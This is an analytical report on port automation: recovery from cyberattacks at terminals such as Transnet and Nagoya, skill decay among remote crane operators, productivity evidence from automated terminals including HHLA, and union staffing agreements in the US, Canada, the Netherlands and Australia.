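### Starting up again

The backlog can outlast the outage by weeks. DP World gives no figure for its own, but Miller (2023), in *DP World Battles Cyberattack Fallout in Australian Ports*, an article for investors, puts it at 30,000 containers. The company expected to move about 5,000 on the first day, according to DW. If B is the backlog, h the number of containers handled per day and a the number of new ones per day, the time to clear it is:

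T = B / (h − a)

At 5,000 containers a day, a terminal would clear a backlog of 30,000 in six days if no new ones arrived. If 4,000 new ones arrived every day (an assumed figure), the backlog would shrink by only 1,000 a day and take 30 days to clear. A terminal that normally runs close to capacity recovers slowly from even a short stop, so a manual fallback that keeps a third of the containers moving may be more valuable for the backlog it prevents than for the cargo it delivers.

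Restarting too soon is also risky. Transnet, South Africa's state port operator, found malicious software in its terminal operating system on Friday 4 December 2026 and isolated the system. It tried to restore the system that night and detected more malicious activity an hour later, according to The Maritime Executive's *South Africa’s Transnet Reports Quick Recovery After Cyberattack*. That Sunday it declared force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company from obligations it can't meet because of events beyond its control.

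The second attempt was more gradual. Transnet restored its internal systems first, starting with one of Durban's terminals on the Monday morning. It planned to bring back the rest two at a time, according to ABC News' *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack* (2026). Its chief executive expected all five affected terminals to be fully running by that evening. On Tuesday all five were handling ships, but at about 70% of capacity, according to SAnews' *Transnet Port Terminals resumes container operations* (2026). Staff had checked performance and data at each terminal before handing it back, and left the links to customers and other companies until last, according to Gibson's *Transnet Port Terminals resumes container operations* (2026).

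In the Transnet outage, a second record of the cargo was more useful than a second way to drive a crane. People drive the machines in Transnet's container yards, so drivers and cabs were available throughout. The terminals still stopped, and Transnet sent trucks with general cargo away to concentrate on refrigerated containers. Another Durban terminal stayed open because it runs on an independent system.

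Nagoya's restart also depended on having an accurate record of the containers in the yard. Technicians had rebuilt the servers from backups by noon on the second day, but they found malware in the restored copies and spent the night removing it. The backups went back only three days, too short a period to be sure that one was clean. Two parts of the system then could not exchange data until about 2:15 p.m. on the third day. Once they could, staff began comparing the data with the containers actually in the yard, and each terminal reopened when it was ready. About 60 people were re-entering lost data by then, according to a Japan Times report cited by MSSP Alert.

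An automated yard can't skip that comparison, because a stacking crane may lower its gripping frame onto a container that isn't supposed to be there, while a driver sent to an empty slot would look around. The terminal also has to find out where every vehicle stopped, and whether the technicians who moved some of them by hand have left the area. Nagoya had a continuity plan for natural disasters but none for a software failure, and MLIT found that hardly any Japanese terminal had one. MLIT now recommends regular drills. Transnet credited its quick recovery to investments and procedures that followed a worse attack in 2021, when staff had to process cargo by hand. That is the company's own judgement, but it is consistent with how quickly Transnet isolated the system.

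Attacks like these are common enough to plan for. Greig (2026), in *Port of Rotterdam investigating theft of employee data*, mentions that the port authority at Santos in Brazil had to work manually for days in November 2026. The authority was still restoring systems weeks later, according to The Maritime Executive's *Cyber Incident Disrupts IT Systems at Port of Santos for Weeks*.

### Which skills remote operators still use

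Nagoya's ships kept moving because a few older workers remembered how to work without the software. Bainbridge predicted that automated plants would rely on such people until they retired, and the ministry's remark is about as close as port evidence comes to confirming this. The remark also shows that these workers could still do the job the old way, though slowly, after years without practice.

Skill decay is the loss of a practised ability through lack of use. Working without the software takes at least three abilities, which may decay at different rates. The first is the hand control needed to lower a swinging 30-tonne container onto a trailer without hitting anything. The second is diagnosis, or working out why a machine has stopped. The third is knowledge of the yard: what is stored where, what has to move first, and which shortcut will block a lane an hour later.

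Remote operators get much more practice at some terminals than at others. In Tianjin, a person guides every container on or off a street truck, so operators control the last few metres by hand every day. At a yard where the cranes load and unload trucks by themselves, operators may use the joysticks only for exceptions. Neither group drives a full crane cycle from the cab, and nobody practises driving the vehicles that have no cab.

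Handling exceptions also gives operators practice in diagnosis, but mostly on the same few faults. Dealing with many badly parked trucks teaches an operator little about a drifting position sensor. Operators probably get the least practice in using knowledge of the yard, because software plans the yard and they deal with one crane at a time. Process controllers know more about the flow of containers, but they learn it from screens that also stop working when the software fails.

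No published study seems to have measured skill decay among port crane operators. Terminals do use simulators, as HHLA did to retrain its crane drivers, but training people for remote work doesn't test whether they can still do the old job two years later. A licence shows that somebody once met a standard, and renewing it shows little more unless the renewal includes a practical test. It is also unclear whether any automated terminal schedules regular shifts of manual driving to keep people in practice.

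Research on training operators of other kinds of crane doesn't show whether people keep the skill either. *Assessment of the Competency and Safety Behaviour of Crane Operator Trainees* (Krolas, Trzcieliński and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 people in Poland who had learned to use an overhead crane through theory, virtual reality and practice on a real machine. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated themselves highest on safety behaviour, at 3.51, and lowest on maintenance and inspection, at 2.68. Nobody tested them before the training or again later. The paper also notes the lack of a worldwide standard for assessing crane trainees, which would make it hard to compare terminals even if they all published their results.

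### What pilots and endoscopists lost

Airline pilots are the best-studied case. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which 16 airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

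*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reports less reassuring results on hand control. 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots did, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience. These results are compatible with the more reassuring one if disuse leaves pilots able to fly the aircraft, but less precisely.

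Neither experiment followed the same pilots over time, so neither directly measured a loss. Some of Casner's pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also fly different aircraft, and 16 people is a small sample. If the pattern carries over to cranes, though, weaker joystick skills would be a fairly small problem, and weaker skills in the rest of the job would be a larger one. A crane operator who has lost some precision can slow down, but moving carefully won't help an operator who has lost track of the yard.

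Evidence on AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after, when doctors used it for only some patients. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

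| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations, so they had already learned the skill. The drop remained after adjusting for differences such as patients' age and sex.

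The drop in detection may have other causes, because the study compared periods before and after AI arrived, and other things changed between them. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, a rise of 74%, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with AI, detection was lower than it had been before AI arrived. Since this kind of software usually raises detection, that suggests that either the patients or the working conditions had changed. The doctors may also have kept their skill but got used to being prompted, in which case a few weeks without the software might restore their attention. At a terminal, lost skill and lost attention would have much the same effect on the first day of an outage, but they would call for very different training.

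Remote crane operators have handed over most of the physical work and, in many yards, all of the planning, whereas the endoscopists still did the whole examination by hand and lost a little vigilance. The Polish centres saw a measurable change within three months, whatever caused it, so there is no reason to assume that a port would have years before a change appeared.

### What a port study would have to measure

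A useful study would first test drivers before they leave the cab. Terminals already put them on a simulator at that point, so recording a standard test would take little extra work. The drivers would repeat the test after six months, a year and two years. Drivers who stay in the cab would be one comparison group. Better still, the terminal could choose at random which remote operators get a manual shift every month, and see whether it helps them keep the skill.

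Each ability needs its own test. For hand control, researchers could record the time per container, the error in its final position and any contact with other objects. For diagnosis, they could stage rare faults and count how often operators identify the cause. Knowledge of the yard is harder to test, but researchers could base a test on what happened at Nagoya. They could switch off the planning screens, give people a printed list, and count the wrong containers and unnecessary moves while those people work a simulated ship. The study would also have to log how much manual driving each person does, because job titles don't reliably show this.

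Size would be a problem. Suppose operators with regular manual shifts identify 80% of unusual faults and those without identify 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many tests:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

If each person attempts ten faults and the results are independent, each group needs 29 people. But one person's results resemble each other, so ten tests of one operator provide less information than one test each of ten operators. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between a person's results, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 55 people per group. HHLA's 70 retrained drivers would make two groups of 35. A terminal of that size could detect a large loss of skill alone, but detecting a moderate loss would require several terminals to use the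 same test and pool their results.

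## What the productivity studies measured

No terminal is known to test whether its remote operators keep their skills, but all terminals record how many containers they handle. If weak oversight greatly reduces output, some of the loss should appear in comparisons of automated and conventional terminals. Most of these comparisons rely on what managers say in surveys and interviews, because terminal operators usually keep performance data confidential. "Productivity" also has several different meanings across the comparisons.

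### Measures that can disagree

The crane rate, the measure used for Auckland, covers one ship crane at a time. Berth productivity adds up the work of all the cranes on a ship, so it more directly reflects how long the ship stays in port. A terminal with a lower crane rate can finish a ship sooner if it uses more cranes. For a ship that needs 3,000 moves, four cranes at 30 moves an hour each take 25 hours, while five cranes at 25 moves an hour each take 24.

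A crane that is slower per hour can also handle more containers in a day. A crane that makes 35 moves an hour for 20 hours handles 700 containers, and one that makes 30 moves an hour around the clock handles 720. The longer hours help only if there is work to do. A few of the people GAO interviewed said that truckers don't want to come at all hours and that warehouses are not always open. According to Knatz and colleagues, Chinese terminals already worked day and night, so longer hours were not a main reason for them to automate.

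Throughput per hectare measures how well a terminal uses its land. Automated cranes can stack containers more densely, which raises capacity but can slow each retrieval. Cost per container depends on which costs the terminal includes. Automation usually lowers the wage bill and raises equipment costs, so a terminal can report lower operating costs and still earn a poor return on its investment.

### What managers told the researchers

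In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed more than 40 people, including port managers from China, Europe, the Middle East, Singapore and the United States, equipment suppliers, shipping companies and academics. The respondents expected automation to cut operating costs by 25 to 55% and raise productivity by 10 to 35%. They reported that at existing automated ports, operating costs had fallen by only 15 to 35% and productivity had fallen by 7 to 15%. The expected savings are easy to mistake for results. Knatz and colleagues' literature review gives 25 to 55% as McKinsey's conclusion about what automation could save, but omits the smaller savings that ports had achieved.

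Lower output can cancel much of a saving. Let c be the fall in total operating costs and p the fall in the number of containers handled. The new cost per container, as a share of the old one, is:

(1 − c) / (1 − p)

If costs and output both fall by 15%, the ratio is 0.85 / 0.85 = 1, and the terminal saves nothing per container. If costs fall by 35% and output by 7%, the ratio is 0.65 / 0.93 ≈ 0.70, a saving of 30%. McKinsey doesn't specify whether its cost figures are totals or per container, so this adjustment may not be needed. It estimated that a new automated terminal had to cut operating costs by 25% to justify the investment, or cut them by 10% and raise productivity by 30%. At some automated ports, the return on capital was up to one percentage point below the industry norm of about 8%.

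McKinsey ran the survey alongside a forum it hosted with the Shanghai port group, shortly before the group opened its automated terminal at Yangshan. Several kinds of respondent had reasons to speak well of automation, which makes their disappointment more credible. But the respondents gave opinions instead of operating records, and some had apparently never worked on an automation project. The survey is also old, and most of China's automated terminals have opened since.

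In 2021 the International Transport Forum made the weaker claim that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts", as quoted in Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). That would be true even if the two were equally productive. The Forum found that a port's size, location, organisation and specialisation mattered more than automation. If it compared whole ports, as the wording suggests, it could have missed gains or losses at automated terminals that handle only part of their port's traffic.

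The Forum also thought automation suited terminals with steady traffic, and so was less suitable for transhipment, where containers move from one ship to another and volumes fluctuate more. Some of GAO's interviewees thought transhipment terminals were better suited to automation because they handle fewer trucks and trains. Singapore's port officials said their large share of transhipment was a key reason to automate. Both arguments are plausible, since the amount of work and its complexity are separate considerations. Knatz and colleagues found no strong relationship between transhipment and automation.

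In 2023, GAO looked for better evidence by searching several databases for studies published since 2018, but found too few to draw broad conclusions. It also asked for data on the effects of automation, but none were available. It therefore relied on interviews with 34 organisations, 25 of them ports or terminal operators. At least 23 of the 34 said that automation can increase capacity and improve efficiency, while a few (GAO's term for three to 11) said automated equipment may be less productive than conventional equipment. These answers are compatible because a yard can hold more containers while moving each one more slowly. Two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, said their automated equipment was still slower after several years, which they had not expected.

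GAO's interviewees were more positive about automating paperwork, and most said that systems such as automated gates had improved performance. A finding that "automation" raises or lowers productivity is therefore not very informative unless the study specifies which part of the terminal the software runs.

The survey by Knatz and colleagues covers more automated terminals than any of these studies. Between February and July 2021, senior managers at 32 of the world's 62 operating automated terminals rated 14 possible reasons for automating on a scale of 0 to 7, and then rated the benefits they had obtained. Safety ranked first both as a reason and as a benefit. Every terminal reported at least some reduction in the cost of handling a container, though 38% had expected a slightly larger one. Truck times improved more than managers had expected, but the terminals did less well than expected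 at handling large ships, working around the clock and meeting the performance targets set by shipping lines.

This suggests that automation has done better on the land side of the terminal than at the quay, which fits with how hard ship cranes are to automate. The ratings don't show how large any benefit was, because one manager's 7 could be a smaller saving than another's 4. Managers were also judging their own projects, and had to recall their original expectations years after the decision. None of Australia's six automated terminals replied, and terminals with disappointing results may have been less willing to take part.

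### The few crane rates available

Few actual performance figures are public. An executive at a global port operator gave McKinsey typical crane rates. Knatz and colleagues cite another figure from the rating agency Moody's, and a third from a terminal manager who asked to remain anonymous.

| What was compared | Automated or remote | Comparison | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated and conventional terminals | Low 20s moves an hour | High 30s at many conventional terminals | One executive, quoted by McKinsey |
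| TraPac, Los Angeles | 20 moves an hour at first | 27 planned | Moody's, cited by Knatz and colleagues |
| Ship cranes with remote operators | Cycles 20 to 30% longer | Cranes with drivers on board | One manager, quoted by Knatz and colleagues |

A cycle that takes 20 to 30% longer means 17 to 23% fewer moves an hour, because 1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83 and 1 / 1.3 ≈ 0.77. The executive's figures imply a gap of around 40%, far more than the 7 to 15% in McKinsey's survey. The executive may have compared new automated terminals with some of the best conventional ones.

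TraPac's planned rate was a target, so missing it doesn't show that drivers would have done better. APM Terminals directly compared its two terminals in Rotterdam, and the automated one, Maasvlakte II, had not reached the productivity of the older one. The company said the new terminal was too small to get the full benefit of automation, and planned to expand it from 86 to 180 hectares. That explanation also helped justify the expansion, but it can be tested, because if scale was the problem, productivity should rise as volumes grow.

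### The case from China

The best evidence for automation comes from China. Qingdao's automated terminal has reported records of more than 50 containers per crane-hour on individual ships, well above the figure McKinsey's executive gave for conventional terminals. Yangshan came first in the World Bank's Container Port Performance Index for 2023, which compares how long ships spend in port.

These results make it hard to argue that automated terminals are inherently slow, but they don't show how much automation contributed. The operator reported the Qingdao records itself, and a record on one ship can be far above the yearly average, especially if the containers were conveniently arranged on board. The ranking covers all of Yangshan, including its conventional terminals, and a port can turn ships around quickly by putting more cranes on each one. Port Technology's *The Top 10 Ports for Berth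 Productivity* quotes Olaf Merk of the International Transport Forum, who attributed differences in how fast ports work ships to customers and location as well as automation.

Broader claims about automated terminals often appear as background in papers on other topics. *Modelling of integrated scheduling problem of capacitated equipment systems* cites an evaluation of 20 automated terminals, including Shanghai, that found clear advantages in performance and profitability. *Spatiotemporal Coordination of Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles in Automated Container Terminals*, published in 2026, states that automation has made ship and yard cranes more productive, but that congestion among the vehicles running between them still limits terminals. Both of these papers are about scheduling, so they are weaker support than a direct comparison would be.

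Qingdao and the fourth phase of Yangshan were also designed for automation from the start, an advantage that has little to do with software. A terminal that converts while operating, as Auckland's did, has to give up some capacity and run two systems side by side. Hamburg is now going through a larger conversion.

### HHLA in 2026

*Hamburg terminal disruptions hit throughput* (Strong, 2026) reports that HHLA handled 4.446 million TEU in the first nine months of 2026, 7.3% less than a year earlier. Operating profit in its container business fell by 51.3%. The table adds the earlier figures from HHLA's *Interim Statement January – September 2025*.

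| January to September | Throughput (million TEU) | Container operating profit (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.496 | 51.0 |
| 2025 | 4.798 | 60.4 |
| 2026 | 4.446 | 29.4 |

Throughput in 2026 was only about 1% below its 2024 level. The drop from 2025 was larger because 2025 was a strong year. Profit was still 42% lower than in 2024, so the strong results in 2025 don't explain most of the fall in profit.

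Almost all the lost volume was in Hamburg, where HHLA is adding automation to working terminals. The company blamed much of the trouble in the third quarter on industrial action and the ramp-up of further automation. It also named bad weather, changing trade flows, and higher wages and energy costs. Chief executive Jeroen Eijsink said that "operationally we are not yet where we want to be" and that the company would concentrate on stabilising its automated processes.

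A terminal has to pay for its cranes, land and much of its workforce however many containers arrive, so a moderate loss of traffic can halve its profit even if the machines cost no more to run. The halving of profit at HHLA's container business therefore doesn't mean that automation halved productivity. The business had revenue of €641.8 million in the first nine months of 2025. At the same revenue per container, losing 7.3% of the containers would have cut revenue by about €47 million. If HHLA had saved a third of that through lower costs, profit would have fallen by about €31 million, which is the actual fall. This is only an illustration, because the one-third share is an assumption and HHLA's prices and costs both changed.

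In May HHLA (2026) reported that harsh winter weather had at times limited work at its Hamburg terminals. By July automation work and rail construction had disrupted operations more than the company expected, according to Air Freight News' *HHLA lowers expectations for the 2026 financial year* (2026). HHLA cut its forecast for group operating profit from €175–195 million to €150–170 million, and in October cut it again, to €115–135 million. *HHLA cuts full-year earnings forecast* (Strong, 2026) lists among the reasons for the October cut a write-down in the logistics business, which is not evidence of how well the cranes work.

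To isolate the effect of automation, an analyst would need to know how Hamburg would have performed without it. The port's overall results are a poor guide, because HHLA's own terminals account for a large part of them. dpa-AFX's *Hamburger Hafen hofft nach schlechtem Start auf Erholung* (2026) reports that the port had a dismal start to the year and then clearly recovered. Bremen may also be a misleading comparison, because some of its growth may have been cargo that avoided Hamburg. Comparing the two would then count the same containers twice, as Hamburg's loss and as Bremen's gain. Port Strategy reported strong first-half growth at Bremen's ports in August, the same month that its *HHLA advances remote rail crane operations* (2026) described new remote-controlled rail cranes at Altenwerder.

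The causes may also have made each other worse. A strike leaves a backlog, and a terminal that is still adjusting new machines has less spare capacity to clear it. If so, some output was lost only because the strike and the ramp-up both happened, and there is no correct way to divide that part of the loss between them. Weekly crane rates for each terminal, with strike days and dates of new equipment marked, would narrow the possibilities in a way that company-wide totals can't.

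HHLA was already doing extensive automation work in 2025, when throughput rose by 6.7%. Port Technology's *HHLA revenue and EBIT rise in first nine months of 2025* reports that the company named this work among its reasons for changing that year's forecast. Automation work can therefore coincide with growth, at least in some phases. The trouble in 2026 may have come from starting to use the new systems, when staff have to learn to handle new kinds of exceptions.

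### How much of the loss comes from oversight?

None of these studies measures how much output terminals lose because machines wait for people. GAO's interviewees put no figure on the output lost to exceptions and repairs. McKinsey's respondents ranked exceptions fourth among the main barriers, behind a shortage of skills, poor data and poor coordination between departments. Yet McKinsey also reports that many ports find exceptions the biggest challenge in raising productivity. The ranking covers barriers to automation in general, which may explain the difference.

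A rough calculation shows which of the reported gaps exceptions could explain. Suppose a ship crane would make 30 moves an hour without any exceptions, or one every 120 seconds, and that each exception stops it for four minutes. If a share e of moves needs help, the average move takes 120 + 240e seconds. A 7% fall in the crane rate adds 9 seconds to the average move, and a 15% fall adds 21. The shares of moves that would need help are:

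e = 9 / 240 ≈ 4%

e = 21 / 240 ≈ 9%

Exceptions could therefore plausibly account for the loss in McKinsey's survey, although four minutes per exception is an assumption. They are much less likely to explain TraPac's. A drop from 27 moves an hour to 20 adds about 47 seconds to the average move, so exceptions would have had to stop nearly a fifth of all moves for four minutes each. Knatz and colleagues give a simpler explanation, which is that the terminal had too few shuttle carriers to take containers away from the ship cranes, a shortage that more remote operators would not have fixed.

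Some terminals are short of staff, but the shortage McKinsey's respondents described was mainly of technical specialists. Even experienced engineers can take up to five years to train. Such a shortage would show up more as recurring faults than as long waits for a remote operator. Slow recovery probably matters too because, according to McKinsey, automated ports can't contain a problem within one department as conventional ports can. A stopped yard crane can hold up vehicles and then a ship. The usual statistics would record this as a low crane rate at the quay, even though the fault began in the yard.

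### What output pressure does to intervention

Managers who want more output could hire more people to help the machines. In the earlier queue example, with one operator for 25 yard cranes and 5.4% of moves needing help, the terminal lost 11% of its output. A second operator would cut that loss to about 4%, adding roughly 35 moves an hour. If the operator costs €70 an hour (an assumed figure), each extra move costs about €2. HHLA's container business earned about €134 in revenue per TEU in 2025. A container needs several moves and revenue isn't profit, but the second operator would probably still be worth the money on a busy day. On a quiet day, the cranes would have time to catch up without one.

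When companies justify automation by promising lower labour costs, they discourage managers from adding operators, because an additional operator looks like a broken promise even when the cranes move more containers as a result. None of the American terminals in Knatz and colleagues' survey achieved the labour savings it had expected, possibly because of wage guarantees for workers displaced by automation. Managers at those terminals might find it especially hard to ask for more staff.

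It is usually better to prevent exceptions than to clear them faster. More than 60% of the operators in McKinsey's survey agreed that when a port has many exceptions, it is probably because the port automated its old procedures without simplifying them first. Fixing this takes time and may mean delaying the next stage of automation. HHLA now expects to invest less in 2026, partly because it has rescheduled some projects. The rescheduling could be a sensible response to unstable systems or a way to save cash in a bad year, and it may well be both.

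A terminal can also reduce exceptions by making its machines less cautious. It could allow a crane to set containers down further out of line, or stop asking a clerk to confirm numbers that the cameras read with low confidence. This would be an improvement if the old limits were too strict. Otherwise, the crane rate would still rise at first, because a container put in the wrong place counts as a completed move, and the mistake would appear only when another crane went to fetch that container. None of these studies reports errors or interventions alongside crane rates, so a reader can't tell whether a terminal has solved its exceptions or stopped detecting them.

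## What unions and employers have fought over and agreed

Managers at many ports cannot decide alone how many people help the machines. Labour contracts can also set how many machines each person handles, who may drive them and where the driver sits. The rules differ widely even for one change, such as moving the driver of a ship-to-shore crane from the cab to a desk. HHLA is making this change in Hamburg, but a contract on the US East and Gulf coasts bans it until the end of September 2030. In Western Australia, a judge ruled in July 2026 that the move did not count as automation.

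Unions negotiate these rules mainly to protect jobs and pay, and often defend them as safety measures too. A rule can do both, but a terminal can employ more people without giving anyone a better view of the machines or more power to stop them.

### The US East and Gulf coasts

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Its contract with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), already banned fully automated terminals and equipment, and allowed partial automation only with protections for workers (S&P Global, 2023). When that contract expired in the autumn of 2024, the union struck for three days. According to S&P Global (2024), it wanted to delete the wording that allowed any automation. USMX wanted to keep what the old contract allowed and add a way to consider more automation.

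The employers argued in USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that most ports have no room to expand, so they can handle more cargo only by fitting more containers into the same space. They denied wanting to eliminate jobs, and cited a terminal that could once handle 775,000 containers and nearly doubled its volume after installing modern cranes.

Union members ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. It raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, according to Fortune (2025). Harold Daggett, the union's president, said the contract gave "full protections against automation", as quoted in The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. The text of USMX's *Master Contract* allows more automation than his statement suggests.

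| Equipment or work | Rule until 30 September 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and equipment | Banned |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | Banned |
| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | Keep their current staffing |
| New yard cranes | May be remote, but an operator must control moves that serve ships and trucks |
| New yard cranes, with ship and gate work at the same time | At least one operator per machine |
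| New yard cranes, with ship work only | Local talks set the staffing; the union and USMX must both approve it |

The ban on full automation is narrower than it sounds, because the contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". A stacking crane that needs a remote operator's help a few times a shift arguably has some human interaction. The rules for new yard cranes probably matter more, since they specify what the person does. An operator must control every move to or from a truck, rather than step in only when the crane needs help.

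The contract is less definite about moves within the stack, where software may assist the operator. An appendix argues that skilled operators can work with gaps as small as two inches if they have cameras, alignment guides and controls that reduce swinging, but it cites no trials. It also concedes that operators cannot see directly into a dense stack, and proposes cameras, monitors and augmented reality to address this.

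Employers must follow a set procedure before they buy new technology. An employer describes the technology's effects on safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity, proposes staffing, and lists the work it will create or change. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree, and can watch a demonstration. If they fail, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to settle the matter. If the committee also fails, the dispute must go to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days after the hearing to decide. The procedure can take 210 days plus the hearing, or longer if both sides agree to extend it. Employers can skip most of these steps for minor technology that affects neither staffing nor job functions.

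The union can later demand an audit of whether the technology performs as the employer said it would. Both sides choose the auditor. A terminal that introduces technology in breach of these rules pays $10,000 a day into a local fund for workers. If it refuses to acknowledge the breach, the union may withhold labour.

Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the deal adds one job per semi-automated crane, including at sites that already have such cranes. But the contract's text leaves staffing unchanged on rail-mounted cranes already in use. A local agreement may explain the difference. In New Jersey, according to Labor Notes, the added workers will maintain the equipment, not operate it.

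### What one operator per crane costs

Employers object to minimum staffing mainly because it removes the savings that were supposed to pay for the machines. According to S&P Global, some port directors and terminal operators told GAO that recovering the investment could take a decade or two, by which time the technology might be out of date. Extra wages make the investment take longer to recover.

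The Port of Virginia gives an idea of the amounts involved. According to Labor Notes, it plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116 over several years. Suppose all 36 are working, each makes 20 moves an hour, and operators earn the contract's top basic rate, which has been $54 an hour since October 2026. With one operator per crane, the port needs 36 operators. With six cranes per operator, as in Tianjin, it would need six. The difference per move is:

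(36 − 6) × $54 / (36 × 20) = $1,620 / 720 = $2.25

This leaves out benefits and overtime, and the cost per move doubles if the cranes make only ten moves an hour. It also assumes that one operator could handle six cranes, which depends on how much of the truck work the software does.

The calculation also suggests that the daily penalty alone would not deter a terminal. Even if an auditor treated understaffed cranes as a breach, a terminal running all 36 with six operators would save more than $10,000 in wages in just over six hours. The union's right to withhold labour is the stronger sanction.

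USMX's own argument weakens the employers' objection, because denser stacking raises capacity however many people operate the cranes. A port operator with no room to expand might be willing to pay $2.25 a move to avoid building a new terminal, while one with plenty of land would have less reason to buy the cranes. Minimum staffing therefore probably discourages automation most at ports where lower labor costs would be the only benefit.

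Assigning one operator to each crane would be a poor use of people if operators only handled exceptions. At the rates in the earlier queue example, one crane needs only 1.2 minutes of help an hour. The operator would spend the rest of the hour watching, which Bainbridge thought people do badly. The requirement that operators control ship and truck moves avoids this and keeps them in practice.

Minimum staffing also gives a terminal more people to call on when many cranes stop at once. With 25 operators, restarting 25 cranes after a bad software update would take about two minutes instead of 50, if the operators could still connect to them.

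### Accepting the machines in return for something else

Dockworkers on the US West Coast belong to a different union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which has mostly bargained over the terms of automation instead of trying to ban it. Its Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960 let employers introduce labour-saving machines in exchange for paying into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Its 2008 contract accepted fully mechanised and robotic terminals, and in return union members gained maintenance and repair work on the new equipment.

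Unions can reasonably ask for maintenance work, since automated machines still need plenty of it. But the new jobs may be fewer than the old ones and require different skills. S&P Global reported that Daggett, who opposes the West Coast approach, showed his own union's delegates a video claiming that automation had reduced dockworker jobs at Los Angeles and Long Beach by some 600. That figure depends heavily on what employment would have been without the machines. If cargo grows, a terminal can employ as many people as before and still employ fewer than it otherwise would have.

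In 2024, foremen at ports in British Columbia, Canada, fought DP World over how many foremen the company had to employ to supervise work it was automating. That November, the port employers locked out foremen across the province, and the federal labour minister ended the stoppage by ordering binding arbitration. An employer can argue that a smaller crew needs less supervision. The foremen's best reply is that some of their work, such as keeping people out of the danger area and dealing with unusual cargo, has little to do with crew size. A good staffing rule would list such tasks before setting a number, and an arbitrator who hasn't worked at the terminal would need evidence about how long those tasks take.

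Rotterdam's dockworkers sought security for existing workers rather than a fixed number of posts. In January 2016 they struck for 24 hours over the jobs they expected to lose to the new automated terminals at Maasvlakte. The settlement that summer ruled out compulsory redundancies until July 2020. Such a guarantee protects workers' incomes without specifying what work they do. It may also keep experienced drivers at the port for a few more years, which would help in an outage like Nagoya's.

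Some strikes at automating ports are not about automation. Workers stopped six German seaports for a day in August 2026 over pay and contract length, according to The Maritime Executive's *German Seaports Paralyzed by Daylong Strike Over Contract Impasse*. The union Ver.di wanted an 8.2% raise on a 12-month contract, and employers offered 5.1% over 19 months. HHLA was among the companies affected, so the industrial action it later blamed for part of its poor results should not count as resistance to its new cranes.

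### DP World's plans in Australia

Unlike the US contract, DP World's agreements with its Australian workforce let the company decide to automate and then require it to negotiate the consequences. *DP World Sydney Ltd v Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union* (Shariff, 2026) sets out the process in full.

The company must tell employees and their representatives once its board has approved a significant change to how a terminal operates. Talks with the union start at least nine months before the new system goes live. They cover roles, rosters and labour arrangements, with a 32-hour week unless both sides agree otherwise. Unresolved points go to a three-member panel between six and three months before the system goes live, and the panel's decision is binding. Anyone who loses a job because of the change receives 15 weeks' extra redundancy pay, although the panel can reduce this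 for employees who take unlawful industrial action.

The two sides went to court over who sits on the panel. Several employees argued that the workforce should nominate a member separately from the union, which would have left the company choosing only one of the three members. Shariff rejected this in May 2026, ruling that the company and the union each nominate one member and jointly agree on the head. Shariff also treated the panel's decisions as binding on the company and the union but not on individual employees, who keep their own rights to be consulted and to raise disputes.

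The company must give the union information that includes ship schedules, forecasts of idle shifts, roster options and the results of its labour modelling. A union needs these to negotiate hours and jobs. The clause allows for other information too, but doesn't specifically require records of collisions, emergency stops or requests for help. A panel could therefore set the number of remote operators without knowing how often the machines need them.

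The Maritime Union of Australia began a public campaign against DP World's driverless trucks in July 2026. According to The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*, the union said automation and AI could threaten up to 1,000 jobs, about 60% of the company's dockworkers, and demanded a 28-hour week with no loss of pay. It also objected to software that would schedule dockworkers' shifts, a task office staff normally do. The union cannot lawfully strike before its agreement expires in 2028.

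DP World rejected the job estimate, saying its assumptions did not match the company's plans, according to Freight News' *Dockworkers demand 28-hour week over AI*. The estimate comes from a report the union commissioned from CICTAR, a pro-union group that researches corporate tax. "Up to 1,000" is also a maximum, not a forecast. DP World could make its objection more convincing by publishing its own estimate, since the agreement already requires it to share its labour modelling with the union.

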